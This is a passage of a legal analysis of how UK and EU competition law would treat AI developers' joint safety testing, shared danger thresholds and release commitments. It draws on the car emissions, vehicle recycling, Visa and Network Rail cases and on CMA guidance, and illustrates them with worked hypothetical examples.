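The car emissions case was the European Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, and the Commission reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. It did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits, and it found no indication that the companies had coordinated the use of devices to cheat emissions tests.

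According to Daily Sabah, Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust violation for the first time, and that no customers had suffered harm. BMW said in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it had consistently built tanks well above the agreed size. The Commission still fined both companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the companies never carry it out. By the same reasoning, a developer that agreed with its competitors to limit safety testing to two weeks could infringe the prohibition even if it secretly tested for six.

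AI developers could create a similar ceiling indirectly by agreeing how many staff and how much computing power each would devote to testing, which might limit how thoroughly any of them could test. A common minimum is legally much safer if its text makes clear that any developer may run harder tests, spend more on them and tell customers that it has done so. Developers may still all choose to stop at the minimum, which is lawful if each decides independently, but they should not assure one another that they will.

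### The technical cooperation that the Commission accepted

The carmakers' meetings also included much cooperation that the Commission saw no reason to pursue. Its competition department listed eight examples in a letter to the companies (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). The letter is guidance from officials rather than a formal decision, and the AI parallels in the table are inferences.

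| What the carmakers did together | Why the department accepted it | Possible AI parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for releasing AdBlue | Each company set the data for its own cars | Shared testing software that each developer configures |
| Focused joint development on liquid-based systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies | Joint work on one safety method, with no ban on others |
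| Standardised the opening for refilling the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money | A common file format for test results |
| Wrote requirements for parts | These were minimums that each company could exceed | Minimum tests before release |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one product for all the cars | Common quality requirements for purchased test data |
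| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Customers did not appear to choose cars on this basis | Similar wording for safety warnings |
| Discussed a refilling network | The companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Planning shared testing facilities from industry totals |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They limited it to influencing legislation | A joint response to a government consultation |

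In several cases the department also found no sign that the cooperation made the cleaning systems less effective. AI developers could usefully check whether a common standard would make their models less safe. A common file format does not affect how safe a model is, but a common limit on the number of attacks a tester may try could make every model less safe.

### Agreeing not to advertise better results

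Companies can also restrict competition by agreeing not to publicise their achievements. In its decision of 1 April 2025, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, the CMA found that carmakers had agreed not to advertise that their vehicles exceeded the legal minimums for recyclability (85%) and recoverability. The agreement lasted from May 2002 to September 2017. From June 2007, all the companies except Renault also agreed not to advertise the percentage or mass of recycled material in new cars.

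The carmakers recorded their understanding in a document called the ELV (end-of-life vehicle) Charta, which was meant to "avoid a competitive race". They also enforced it against one another. When Nissan advertised its Leaf as 99% recyclable in 2011, a Jaguar Land Rover employee complained to industry colleagues that Nissan had breached the agreed position. There was some concern that the figure was inaccurate, because it might have followed a Japanese definition, but in most of the messages the objection was that Nissan had broken the agreement.

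The CMA treated the agreement as a restriction by object. It accepted that recyclability might not have been a key consideration for many customers, but found that they were at least potentially interested in it. By withholding the information, the companies could also delay recyclability becoming more important to customers. This reasoning could apply to AI safety tests that few customers currently ask about. Developers would be unwise to assume that they can suppress the results because nobody chooses a model based on them.

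As in *BIDS*, a good motive did not help the companies. An Opel employee told the CMA that the companies had feared a contest of exaggerated claims, in which someone would eventually report recycling more than 100% of a car. AI developers worried about misleading safety claims could instead agree on how to calculate a score and leave each company free to publish its own score.

The decision also covered a second infringement, an agreement not to pay companies for recycling customers' old vehicles. The fines for both totalled £77,688,917, including about £61.9 million for the advertising agreement, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*. Ten manufacturers and two trade associations paid, while Mercedes-Benz received immunity for reporting the conduct. On the same day, the European Commission fined 15 manufacturers and the European association about €458 million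 over the recycling of old vehicles, according to Bird & Bird's *EU*.

The CMA fined the European association £114,000 and the British one £46,800. These fines were small, but they show that a standards group can itself be liable. The European association had chaired meetings and intervened when a manufacturer broke the agreement. An AI industry body would run the same risk if it awarded a certification mark on condition that developers advertised only that they had passed, and then told one developer to withdraw an advertisement giving its higher score.

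The CMA cited the European Commission's emissions decision in support of its reasoning, but noted that the emissions agreement affected the cars themselves, whereas the advertising agreement only limited what the companies told customers about them. Some carmakers exceeded the recycling requirements, but the CMA still considered that the agreement could reduce their incentive to invest. AI developers could therefore infringe the prohibition by agreeing to stay silent about their extra safety work, even if they all kept doing that work.

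### Promises to withhold a model that fails

So far, the consortium's members are free to release a model whatever its score. They may also want to promise not to release a model that fails. That promise would be narrower than a general pause in development, because members could still release models that pass, but it would still take the standard outside the safe harbour.

The CMA illustrates the difference with electronics manufacturers that have substantial market shares and develop a new audiovisual standard. They are unlikely to infringe the prohibition if the process is open and transparent and they remain free to make other products. If they agree to make only products that meet the standard, they are likely to restrict competition by limiting variety and innovation. The CMA adds that this commitment could be a restriction by object in certain circumstances.

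In a hypothetical example of a shared threshold for dangerous capability, the consortium writes a test, scored from 0 to 100, of how much a model helps an unskilled person plan a cyberattack. It agrees that a score above 40 indicates serious danger. Ash's next model scores 25, Birch's 30, Cedar's 45 and Dene's 50.

If the threshold only describes danger, Cedar and Dene must each decide how to respond. Cedar might add a filter and release its model, while Dene might retrain its model. Customers can see the scores and choose between the products. But if all four companies have promised to withhold any model that scores above 40, Cedar and Dene cannot sell theirs. If those models were due to replace everything the two companies sell, the promise would affect products with 9% of the market, or £900 million a year in a £10 billion market. Ash and Birch could gain many of those customers, so they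 would also have a commercial reason to prefer a threshold of 40 to one of 55.

A rule about whether a product may be sold carries more risk than a rule about how to test it. A common test gives companies and customers information but leaves each company to make its own commercial decisions. A rule about release replaces those decisions with a joint one and directly limits supply, which the Competition Act gives as an example of a restriction. A mistake in a release rule also has worse consequences. A developer can ignore a poor test or use a better one, but a badly chosen release threshold keeps safe models off the market.

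Rules about timing carry a similar risk. A standard could require developers to finish a test before release, however long it takes. If it also required everyone to wait sixty days, it would delay a developer that had finished the test in ten.

The consortium could reply that Part 9 mainly concerns useful products that use a different technology, whereas its own threshold would exclude only dangerous products from the market. This is a serious argument, and the CMA's phrase "in certain circumstances" allows for it. But it concerns the benefits of the restriction, which matter mainly when the parties seek exemption under section 9. Exemption would also be difficult because the CMA considers that making a standard binding on an industry is in principle not indispensable.

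The members could make a more limited commitment, promising only that any model they advertise as meeting the standard will have passed the test. Cedar could still release its model with a score of 45, but it could not use the mark. The European Commission considered a similar limit in a case about video cassette recorders, where Philips had required manufacturers using its system to make only equipment that conformed to it. The Commission thought that cassettes and machines would have stayed compatible if the manufacturers had agreed to follow the standard whenever they made that type of equipment, while remaining free to make other types. Any member could also decide independently, and announce as its own policy, that it will never release a model that scores above 40.

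This alternative provides less protection against a reckless developer. If customers do not care about the mark, or a single release could cause severe harm, letting a company sell without it may defeat the purpose. This is the consortium's best reason for wanting a binding promise, but to justify one it would need evidence that voluntary measures had failed or were likely to fail.

### Current industry standards work

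The Frontier Model Forum lists identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards among its main purposes. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes four areas of work: biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. In June 2025, the Forum published *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), one of a series of technical reports on these frameworks. The report describes an emerging consensus on several kinds of risk that the frameworks should cover.

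The reports come close to meeting some of the CMA's conditions. They are public, so any developer can use them, and describing good practice does not oblige anyone to follow it. They are less likely to meet the safe harbour's requirement that all competitors can take part at every stage. The Forum draws on the expertise of its member firms, though it says it works with others in the field. Outsiders would also need timely notice of work in progress, as well as access to the finished reports. These gaps matter little while the reports mainly describe what companies do, but they would matter more if the Forum turned a report into a minimum standard that customers expected every developer to meet.

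Companies' frameworks are still far from a common standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many thresholds used subjective words such as "severe", and most companies kept considerable discretion over whether to pause development.

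This vagueness reduces the risk under competition law, because companies that keep their discretion have promised their rivals very little. It also makes the frameworks less useful for safety, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice from across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The industry could therefore write a much stronger minimum standard from commitments that at least one developer has already made. Setting such a standard should raise few concerns under Part 9 if the process is open and transparent and developers remain free to depart from the standard or exceed it.

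Several companies measure the risk from their own models relative to their competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could allow standards to weaken collectively. Copying it into a joint standard would also be risky under competition law. If developers jointly decided that none of them needed to be safer than the others, that decision would be similar to the ceiling that the carmakers agreed.

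Foreign law may also make some voluntary commitments binding. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. If all four members agreed to include in their Californian frameworks the same rule against releasing a model that fails, the CMA could assess that as a binding commitment to one another.

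## Exempting an agreement on its own merits under section 9

Some cooperation restricts competition and fits no block exemption. Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene set up a joint evaluation programme. One team tests every new model from all four, and no member releases a model until its tests are finished. The programme affects when developers with 51% of sales can launch products, so it probably restricts competition. Their combined share is far above the 20% limit for joint production, and redrafting their contract would not lower it. Most joint projects among the largest developers would have the same problem.

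Such a programme is lawful only if it satisfies section 9 of the Competition Act on its own merits. A good purpose can count at this stage, even if the agreement restricts competition by object. Sidley's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) notes that, according to the CMA, parties to such agreements "should not automatically assume that they are prohibited".

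### The four conditions and their proof

Section 9 of the *Competition Act 1998* sets four conditions, and an agreement must meet all of them:

1. It contributes to improving production or distribution, or to promoting technical or economic progress.
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. It does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products.

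The parties must prove each condition on the balance of probabilities. The leading case on the evidence they need is the UK Supreme Court's *Sainsbury’s Supermarkets Ltd (Respondent) v Visa Europe Services LLC and others (Appellants)* (2020). Shops had sued over the default fees, set under the Visa and Mastercard rules, that a shop's bank pays to the shopper's bank when a shopper pays by card. The Supreme Court rejected the card companies' complaint that the Court of Appeal had asked them for more than ordinary civil proof. It held that the usual standard applied, but that the claimed benefits needed "cogent empirical evidence". According to slides by barristers at Matrix Chambers, the Court of Appeal had held that economic theory was not enough.

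The argument that a race makes every developer test too little is a theory of this kind. The consortium would need evidence that its own members cut their testing because of the race, and that the programme would change what they do.

The CMA looks mainly for complementary skills. If Ash contributes computing power and Cedar knows how to read a model's internal activity, they may find flaws that neither could find alone. Merging four similar teams mostly saves fixed costs, which are less likely to benefit customers than savings in variable costs.

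### The argument from lower risk

The consortium's case for exemption would run roughly as follows:

1. The programme makes it less likely that a member's model will cause serious harm.
2. Reducing that risk improves production or promotes technical progress.
3. Consumers are among the people protected, and their share of the benefit outweighs what they lose from weaker competition.
4. The members could not achieve the same reduction separately or under milder terms.
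5. Enough competition remains.
6. The programme therefore satisfies section 9.

The second premise is fairly safe, because a better method of finding dangerous behaviour is technical progress in the ordinary sense, and a model with fewer flaws is a better product. A programme that only prevents harm to outsiders is a harder case. The CMA's February 2023 draft of its guidance on environmental agreements, the Green Agreements Guidance, accepts as one kind of benefit a reduction in the harm from making or using a product, where the market has failed to address that harm. Its example is greenhouse gas emissions, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model also harms people who neither made nor bought the model.

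The draft environmental guidance excludes agreements with broader social aims, such as better working conditions, but those aims may still count under section 9. The benefits must still be objective, concrete and verifiable, so a consortium would need a more specific claim than "safer AI". It could claim, for example, that the joint team finds a third more of the flaws that let a model help with cyberattacks, if it had the test results to show this.

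### Whether the benefit must reach the buyers

The programme would mean higher prices or later releases for the members' customers, while much of the protection would go to people who never use the models. In the card case, Visa wanted to count the benefits that cardholders received from fees that fell on shops. The UK Supreme Court held that the fair share must go to consumers in the same market, which meant the shops. On that reasoning, making other people safer does not compensate a hospital that pays more for Birch's model.

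But customers are also members of the public. If an attack shut down the electricity grid, a hospital that uses Birch's model would lose power along with everyone else, so its share of the loss avoided by preventing the attack should count. For wider environmental benefits, the CMA generally counts only the proportion that the product's own consumers enjoy.

That proportion may be larger than it first appears, because the CMA defines consumers as all direct and indirect users of the product. A bank that builds its customer service on Birch's model is a consumer, and the people who use that service arguably are too. As more businesses build AI into what they sell, indirect users could grow to include most of the population.

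Customers may also value other people's safety. In an example from the CMA's draft, furniture makers agree to stop using unsustainably grown wood, and prices rise significantly. The furniture is no better, but buyers may be willing to pay more to avoid contributing to deforestation. The makers can count this benefit if they have evidence of it, such as a consumer survey. AI developers could ask their customers how much more they would pay for a model less likely to help a terrorist. The consumer group Which? warned the CMA that such answers tend to reflect people's ability to pay, so a survey could give too much weight to richer customers.

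### The climate exception

The CMA makes one exception to its rule on whose benefits count, for agreements that combat climate change. Under its final guidance of October 2023, quoted by Sidley, it counts "the totality of the climate change benefits to all UK consumers". If delivery companies agree to switch to electric vans and their prices rise, they can weigh the whole benefit to UK consumers from lower emissions against the harm to their own customers.

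The CMA had to reconcile this with the card case. In its draft, it argued that shops and cardholders were essentially separate groups, whereas everyone who buys from the delivery companies also benefits from a more stable climate. Sarah Cardell, explaining the policy as the CMA's chief executive, made the same overlap a condition, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The argument is incomplete because it shows that the buyers gain something, but not that they gain as much as they lose. The CMA added in the draft that it would in any case not prioritise enforcement against climate agreements that followed the guidance, but a court hearing a private claim could still take a stricter view.

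The case for treating AI safety the same way starts from the CMA's reasons. In the draft, the CMA calls climate change a special category of threat because of the size of the risk, the degree of public concern and the UK's binding commitments. It also says that a company may avoid cleaner but more expensive energy unless its competitors switch too. A severe AI accident could also do great harm, including to people outside the market, and could become more likely if no developer wanted to be the first to slow down. The overlap argument is at least as strong for AI, since a developer's customers would be among the victims of a national disaster.

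Others have argued this way. During the CMA's consultation, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb said that the reasons given for climate change applied to all major environmental agreements, and asked the CMA to include pollution and biodiversity threats with worldwide impact. The economics consultancy Frontier Economics, in its submission *The CMA’s draft guidance on environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), called for one approach to every environmental agreement, arguing that the climate approach properly weighed harm outside the market against harm to consumers.

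The CMA still confined the exception to climate change. Slaughter and May's *CMA publishes its sustainability guidance* (2023) explains that, under the final guidance, companies that agree to remove deforestation from their supply chains can count the value of the stored carbon to everyone in the UK, but the ordinary rule applies to the gain in biodiversity. The same division would produce an odd result for the consortium. If joint testing used less electricity than four separate programmes, the members might be able to count the lower emissions for the whole country but count the lower risk of a biological attack only for their own customers.

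AI safety also has no agreed target for acceptable risk, and the climate exception relies on targets. Under the draft, the benefits had to be in line with binding requirements or well-established targets, and the UK has a statutory target of net zero emissions by 2050. Companies can also use the carbon price to convert a tonne of avoided emissions into pounds, but there is no market price for a slightly smaller chance of a disaster.

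In its draft, the CMA justifies the ordinary rule more generally as a way to avoid trading off competition against other policy goals at the expense of a product's consumers. Which?'s *CMA consultation on Draft guidance* supported the CMA's overall balance but warned against a harmful weakening of competition law. If AI safety qualified, companies in medicines, food and banking could ask for the same treatment, and some would have good arguments.

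The reasons about the scale and spread of harm carry over to AI quite well. The reasons that depend on law and measurement do not, at least until Parliament or the government sets a target. The consortium could put the argument to the CMA or a court, but it should not rely on the climate exception when it assesses its own agreement. (The European Commission has no such exception even for climate change, so a programme that also affected EU markets would face the narrower rule there.)

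### Valuing a small chance of a very large loss

The usual starting point is expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would cost £50 billion and the programme lowers its annual probability by 0.2 percentage points, the expected benefit is £100 million a year.

On a sensible reading of the civil standard, the members would have to prove that the programme probably reduces the risk of a disaster, and by roughly how much. They would not have to prove that a disaster was more likely than not without the programme.

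An expected-value calculation can justify almost any agreement if the assumed loss is big enough. Cutting the annual risk of a £5 trillion disaster by 1 in 50,000 also gives an expected benefit of £100 million a year, but no experiment could distinguish that reduction from zero. The demand for empirical evidence therefore matters most for the disasters that most worry safety researchers. A tribunal would have good reason to be wary of a figure that depends almost entirely on the severity of a scenario the parties chose.

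The members could make the estimate more credible by measuring part of it. They might plant 100 dangerous flaws in test models and compare how many the separate teams and the joint team miss. If the separate teams miss 50 and the joint team misses 30, the programme cuts missed flaws by 40%. If risk is proportional to missed flaws, an annual risk of 0.5% would then fall to 0.3%. The 0.5% itself would have to come from records of smaller incidents and expert judgement, and would remain the weakest figure in the calculation.

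Under the CMA's draft, parties need not quantify the benefits if these are obviously large and the harm is small. Otherwise, the CMA expects them to use established methods, including discounting later benefits and testing how the result changes with the assumptions. At an assumed discount rate of 3.5% a year, £100 million of harm avoided in ten years' time is worth about £71 million today.

### A calculation for the joint evaluation programme

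All the figures below are invented. They show which assumptions decide the outcome.

- The four members sell £5.1 billion of models a year, in a market worth £10 billion.
- Each spends £30 million a year on tests that the joint team could run for £60 million in total. This saves £60 million, but the saving is in fixed costs, so only a quarter of it, £15 million, reaches customers.
- The annual chance that one of their models causes a disaster costing people in the UK £50 billion falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.
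- The members' customers would bear 20% of the cost of a disaster.
- The members compete less on testing and have to wait for the joint team. Their customers lose as much as they would from a 1% price rise, or £51 million a year.

| Yearly effect | Counting all UK consumers | Counting only the members' customers |
|---|---|---|
| Saving passed on | £15 million | £15 million |
| Expected harm avoided | £100 million | £20 million |
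| Loss of competition | −£51 million | −£51 million |
| Balance | +£64 million | −£16 million |

The programme passes easily under the climate approach but fails under the ordinary rule, which would require the members' customers to receive at least 36% of the avoided harm for the programme to break even. Their share might reach that level if the CMA counted everyone who uses a service built on the members' models. If it rose to 50%, the programme would have a net benefit of £14 million.

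Survey evidence could also help cover the £16 million shortfall, which is about £3 for every £1,000 that customers spend on the members' models. If customers would willingly pay that much for other people's safety, or to avoid a small risk of ruin, they would be no worse off. This is plausible, since people who buy insurance routinely pay more than their expected loss, but the consortium would need to ask its own customers.

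A programme that does little would fail under either approach. If it lowered the annual risk by only 0.05 percentage points, it would avoid £25 million of expected harm across the whole country, which is £11 million too little even on the wider count. The programme could even increase the risk if the members closed their own testing teams and relied on the joint one.

### Work that each developer would have done alone

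The benefits count only if they depend on the agreement. If Ash would have run the same tests anyway, its customers gain nothing from a promise to run them. In its draft, the CMA describes an industry in which a less polluting material exists but costs significantly more, and no manufacturer adopts it alone. A collective agreement may be necessary there. But where enough customers will pay for a greener product, the CMA expects companies to compete to supply it.

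It is hard to show both that a safety agreement is necessary and that it gives customers a fair share of the benefits. If customers will pay for a test, they clearly benefit from it, but each developer then has a reason to run it without an agreement. If customers will not pay, as may be true of tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, developers have a stronger case that they need an agreement but a weaker case that customers get a fair share.

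An agreement can still meet both conditions. Customers may value a test but be unable to tell which developer ran it properly. They may also be willing to pay for it only if everyone else does, since one customer's choice barely changes the national risk. Under the draft, cooperation may be necessary even where demand exists, if it brings the benefits sooner, more cheaply or to appreciably more of the market. The consortium's best evidence would be internal documents showing that members considered a test, thought it worthwhile and dropped it because running it would let rivals launch first.

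Under the draft, if public rules already address a harm, the parties should also explain what those rules fail to achieve. The consortium could do this quite easily while the UK has no law that requires safety testing before release. Its case would weaken if ministers gained the power to order such tests.

### Clauses that go too far

A restriction is indispensable only if no less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. The members have to justify each clause separately, including any number in it. According to Matrix Chambers' slides, the schemes in the card litigation had to show that the particular level of their fee was necessary. By the same reasoning, evidence that some delay is useful would not justify a delay of sixty days.

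| Clause in the programme | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Members give the joint team access to each new model | Pass, because the team cannot test without it |
| Members wait for the test before release, up to a fixed deadline | Arguable, if finding the flaw after release would be too late |
| Members stay in the programme for three years | Arguable, if they need that time to recover the cost of a testing centre |
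| Members wait sixty more days after passing | Fail, without evidence for that period |
| Members accept tests only from the joint team | Fail, because outside testers could meet the same requirements |
| Members tell one another their launch dates | Fail, because the team can schedule tests confidentially |
| Members add the same testing charge to customers' bills | Fail, because testing does not require a common price |
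| Members limit the size of their models | Fail, unless larger models cannot be tested safely |

A railway case shows how the rule on outside testers might work. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, controlled which contractors could work on its tracks. It accepted safety and quality checks on suppliers only from a scheme called RISQS. Achilles, which offered a competing service, sued and won in the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Achilles Information Limited v Network Rail Infrastructure Limited* (2019). The tribunal found both an anti-competitive agreement and an abuse of dominance, according to *Philip Woolfe and Stefan Kuppen acted for Achilles in successful CAT claim* (2019) by Monckton Chambers, the barristers' chambers that represented Achilles.

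MLex's *Achilles scores win over Network Rail in supplier-program antitrust claim* (2019) reports that the tribunal rejected health and safety as a justification for requiring a single scheme. Network Rail's safety argument was serious, since bad work on a railway can kill people, but Casemine's commentary *Network Rail's RISQS-Only Rule Infringes Competition Laws* explains that less restrictive measures could have achieved similar safety and that the claim for exemption under section 9 failed. The Court of Appeal upheld the result, according to Rail Business Daily.

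Network Rail could still insist that suppliers pass a proper check. By analogy, the consortium could require a demanding test and set strict rules for testers, but it would struggle to justify accepting only its own team's results. An exception might be a test so dangerous that only one secure laboratory could run it. The members would then have to prove that no other laboratory could meet the required security standard.

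### When nearly every developer joins

The last condition is easy for the four members to meet. Developers outside the programme hold 49% of the market, and the members still compete on price and on what their models can do. The CMA's draft treats the condition as satisfied when an agreement covers only some of the businesses in a market.

A safety programme, however, works best when every developer joins. One reckless developer outside it could cause the disaster that the members are trying to prevent, and customers might move to that developer to get new models sooner. The consortium therefore has good reason to recruit the remaining developers, but each one that joins leaves customers with fewer alternatives. If all of them joined, a 1% price effect would cost customers £100 million a year instead of £51 million. The price effect could also be larger, because customers could not avoid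 it by switching. The CMA considers that parties with more market power are less likely to pass benefits on, so wide participation also makes the fair-share condition harder to meet.

The draft guidance allows an agreement to cover a whole market if the companies can still compete on important matters such as price or quality. Under the final guidance, the question is whether "meaningful" competition remains, according to a law firm's note on LexBlog. A programme that only tests models could meet this condition even if every developer joined, because each company would still decide what to build, what to charge and, once the test was over, when to launch.

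A promise by every developer to withhold new models would be much harder to defend. Developers could still compete on the price of their existing models, but they would stop competing to release better ones, which may be the most important kind of competition in this industry. LexBlog's note adds that, under the guidance, an environmental agreement can meet the condition even if it eliminates competition for a limited period. If the CMA took the same view of AI, a pause of a few weeks to repair a flaw found in every developer's models might meet the condition. A pause that lasted until the developers agreed that AI was safe would have no definite end, and the companies it protected from competition would decide when to lift it.

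## Obtaining assurance from the CMA, and the case for guidance on AI

Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dene could gather all the evidence that section 9 requires and still not know whether a court would accept it. They cannot ask the CMA to approve their agreement, because businesses must now judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful. The CMA can reduce their doubt in several ways, but none of them settles the question.

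| Form of assurance | What a business gets | Effect on the CMA | Available for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | A discussion, and possibly further action | None | Yes, if the CMA takes up the issue |
| Short-form opinion | A published answer to a new legal question | Not binding, but the CMA would take it into account | No, the CMA ended the procedure in 2021 |
| Open-door policy | Informal guidance on one agreement | It does not expect to enforce, and holds back from fines while the facts stay the same | No, only for environmental agreements |
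| Prioritisation statement | A public statement that the CMA will not prioritise certain cases | Stands until the CMA revisits it | Not yet |
| Guidance for one sector | Examples of low-risk and riskier cooperation | No promise not to investigate | Not yet |

None of these forms of CMA assurance stops a private claim or binds a foreign authority. Anyone can ask the High Court for an injunction or damages over an alleged infringement, as the CMA (2014) noted in its guidance on short-form opinions, and they do not have to wait for the CMA to act.

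### Asking the CMA informally

The CMA does not give businesses legal advice, but in *Collaborating with other businesses* it says that it may be able to "step in" if uncertainty about the law is discouraging businesses from cooperating in ways that could benefit consumers or the wider economy. It warns that it is unlikely to be able to act in every case. It asks for evidence of such uncertainty by email and is particularly interested in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, one of which, digital and technologies, includes AI.

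Public bodies can also provide this evidence. The CMA's *Competition law guide for public authorities* asks officials to pass on such concerns, as part of a strategy for 2026 to 2029 that includes enabling more cooperation that helps growth. The AI Security Institute could therefore tell the CMA if two developers abandoned a joint test because their lawyers advised against it. Its report would probably carry more weight than the developers' own complaint, because the Institute has nothing to gain from weaker competition.

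Businesses could once seek a more formal short-form opinion, under a trial that the Office of Fair Trading began in 2010 and the CMA continued from 2014. Companies planning an agreement that raised a new or unresolved question could submit a joint statement of facts, and the CMA aimed to publish its answer within two to three months. It did not check the facts, so an opinion based on an incomplete statement was of little use. The opinions did not bind the CMA or the courts.

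A programme for testing rivals' unreleased models would have been a good candidate for the trial, because it raises a new question and the whole industry would benefit from the answer. But the CMA ended the trial on 15 June 2021, having received no application that met its criteria. It said it would still consider giving non-binding views on novel questions, through opinions or other means. The consortium can therefore ask for a view, but the CMA does not have to give one and has set no timetable for doing so.

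### The open-door policy for environmental agreements

Companies planning an environmental agreement can get much more help. Under the CMA's *Green Agreements Guidance*, a business, trade association or non-governmental organisation can ask for informal guidance before entering into the agreement. If the CMA is satisfied, it tells the parties that it does not expect to take enforcement action.

The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the parties must then keep the agreement under review. If important facts or assumptions change and the parties do not adjust the agreement, the CMA may withdraw its protection from fines. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK’s proposal for grocery retailers* adds that this protection does not cover private claims for damages or fines from regulators in other countries.

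That proposal came from the UK branch of the conservation charity WWF. In its guidance, the CMA said it expected WWF-UK and the retailers to take account of suppliers' feedback and to return to the CMA if the feedback raised significant concerns. Similar expectations could help small AI developers that fear a standard written by larger ones.

A later request is even closer to AI safety. The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association, wanted to recommend that its industry use a single company to measure the environmental impact of supply chains. The CMA said it would not expect to take action, according to MLex's *UK builders' merchants get UK guidance on green sustainability cooperation* (2025). An AI industry body might similarly want to recommend one evaluator. It matters that the federation only wanted to recommend the company, because Network Rail lost its case after it refused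 to accept checks from any scheme but one.

According to CMS's *CMA issues informal guidance on Builders Merchants Federation’s supply chain initiative*, this guidance of 28 March 2025 was the third that the CMA had published under the policy. Three in about a year and a half is not many, but each can help other companies with similar plans.

The CMA's open-door policy does not cover an agreement to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the law firm Freshfields, agreements with social aims beyond environmental sustainability fall outside both the policy and its protection from fines. But the CMA created the policy through guidance, so it could probably create a similar one for AI safety without new legislation.

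### The statement on cancer therapies

In November 2023 the CMA gave a different kind of assurance to companies whose medicines doctors combine, mostly to treat cancer. The NHS pays for such a combination only if an official body (in England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE) finds it cost-effective. The CMA's *Prioritisation statement on combination therapies* (2023) reports that since the start of 2017, half of the appraisals of cancer combinations with more than one branded medicine had ended early or found the treatment not cost-effective.

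Suppose the NHS would pay at most £50,000 per patient for a combination of two medicines, and the older one already costs £42,000. The maker of the newer medicine needs £15,000 but can charge only £8,000. The older medicine's maker could pay it the missing £7,000, and might gain from doing so, because patients who live longer also take the older medicine for longer. But the two companies may be competitors, and many companies feared that the CMA would investigate them for negotiating such a payment.

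The industry's trade association designed a procedure for these negotiations. The CMA said it would not prioritise investigating the talks, or an agreement that came out of them, on these conditions:

1. Each medicine has a price agreed with the NHS that its maker cannot raise alone, and doctors do not choose between treatments on price.
2. The companies follow the procedure in good faith, with the aim of making a combination available to NHS patients.
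3. They exchange only public information, listed facts such as the expected number of patients, and whatever else they reasonably need to agree the payment. They do not exchange confidential NHS prices, or figures from which someone could work those prices out.
4. Their agreement contains only terms that the payment needs. It does not fix the price of either medicine or extend to other joint action.
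5. They limit who sees the information and what those people use it for.

The CMA reasoned that companies meeting these conditions had little scope to raise prices or harm patients. It also gave significant weight to the prospect of better treatment for serious diseases. NICE and NHS England had told the CMA that they had considered other solutions and found none that worked.

In its statement, the CMA expressly takes no view on whether the negotiations break the law. Its assurance ends if the market features in the first condition change, and it may revisit the statement at any time. The statement does not mention private claims or foreign authorities, and a decision about the CMA's own priorities could not control either, so a competitor that lost sales because of a payment could still sue.

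### The guidance for universities

The CMA has also written guidance for universities, many of which are short of money and want to share costs. It raised the subject in a blog post, *Supporting higher education providers through beneficial collaborations* (2025), and published the guidance about eight months later.

In *Collaborating with other higher education providers* (2026), the CMA describes several kinds of cooperation unlikely to cause concern, such as sharing libraries or a data centre for AI research. Universities can also compare their performance through an independent consultancy that anonymises and combines the figures. Running courses jointly needs more care, because students may lose a choice. The risk is lower if many other universities offer the course and students will travel to take it.

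The CMA advises universities to define what a project is for, who will benefit, and why each university could not get the full benefit alone. Universities that have assessed a project and still want to discuss it can contact the CMA. The CMA does not rule out investigating any type of project, so its guidance to universities gives less assurance than the cancer statement.

Relying on the examples would be riskier for AI developers than borrowing the method. Two universities that share a data centre learn little about each other's plans for students, but if two AI developers share one, each might learn when the other is training a large model and could guess when that model will launch.

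Osborne Clarke's *Competition* (2026), a law firm's review, says the guidance largely restates existing law for universities. It also describes the CMA as making a concerted effort to remove perceived barriers to cooperation, and suggests that safe harbours like the cancer statement may follow for important areas of university research. If so, AI safety would be a plausible subject for one, since universities and developers both work on it.

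### What a statement on AI safety would have to specify

The CMA could not adapt the cancer statement to AI simply by replacing "medicine" with "model", because the statement depends on a buyer that controls prices and on doctors who do not choose by price. AI developers set their own prices, and their customers compare those prices. The CMA would need another reason to expect little harm, and the most promising is that some safety information is of little commercial use to a rival. This is true of most attack methods and past incidents, but not of release dates.

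For the consortium's database and joint tests, a useful statement would have to settle at least these points:

- **Permitted work.** It could cover exchanges of attack methods, incident reports and test designs, and the testing of unreleased models by an independent body that keeps each developer's results confidential.
- **Who may join.** The exchange should be open to any developer that meets published security conditions.
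- **Hidden signals.** Members should not exchange anything from which a rival could work out a launch date. If Birch always filed a batch of reports three weeks before a launch, the timing alone would reveal its plans. A trustee could release routine reports once a month and send only urgent warnings on the same day.
- **Recipients.** The CMA would have to say which staff may see the reports. Barring everyone who helps decide on releases might leave a developer as small as Dene with nobody able to read them.
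- **Excluded subjects.** Prices, customers, the size of future models and promises to delay or withhold a model would stay outside the statement.
- **Emergencies.** Developers need to know whether they may agree to suspend a feature while they repair a dangerous flaw that affects them all. The CMA could require the AI Security Institute to confirm the flaw, and limit the suspension to, say, fourteen days.
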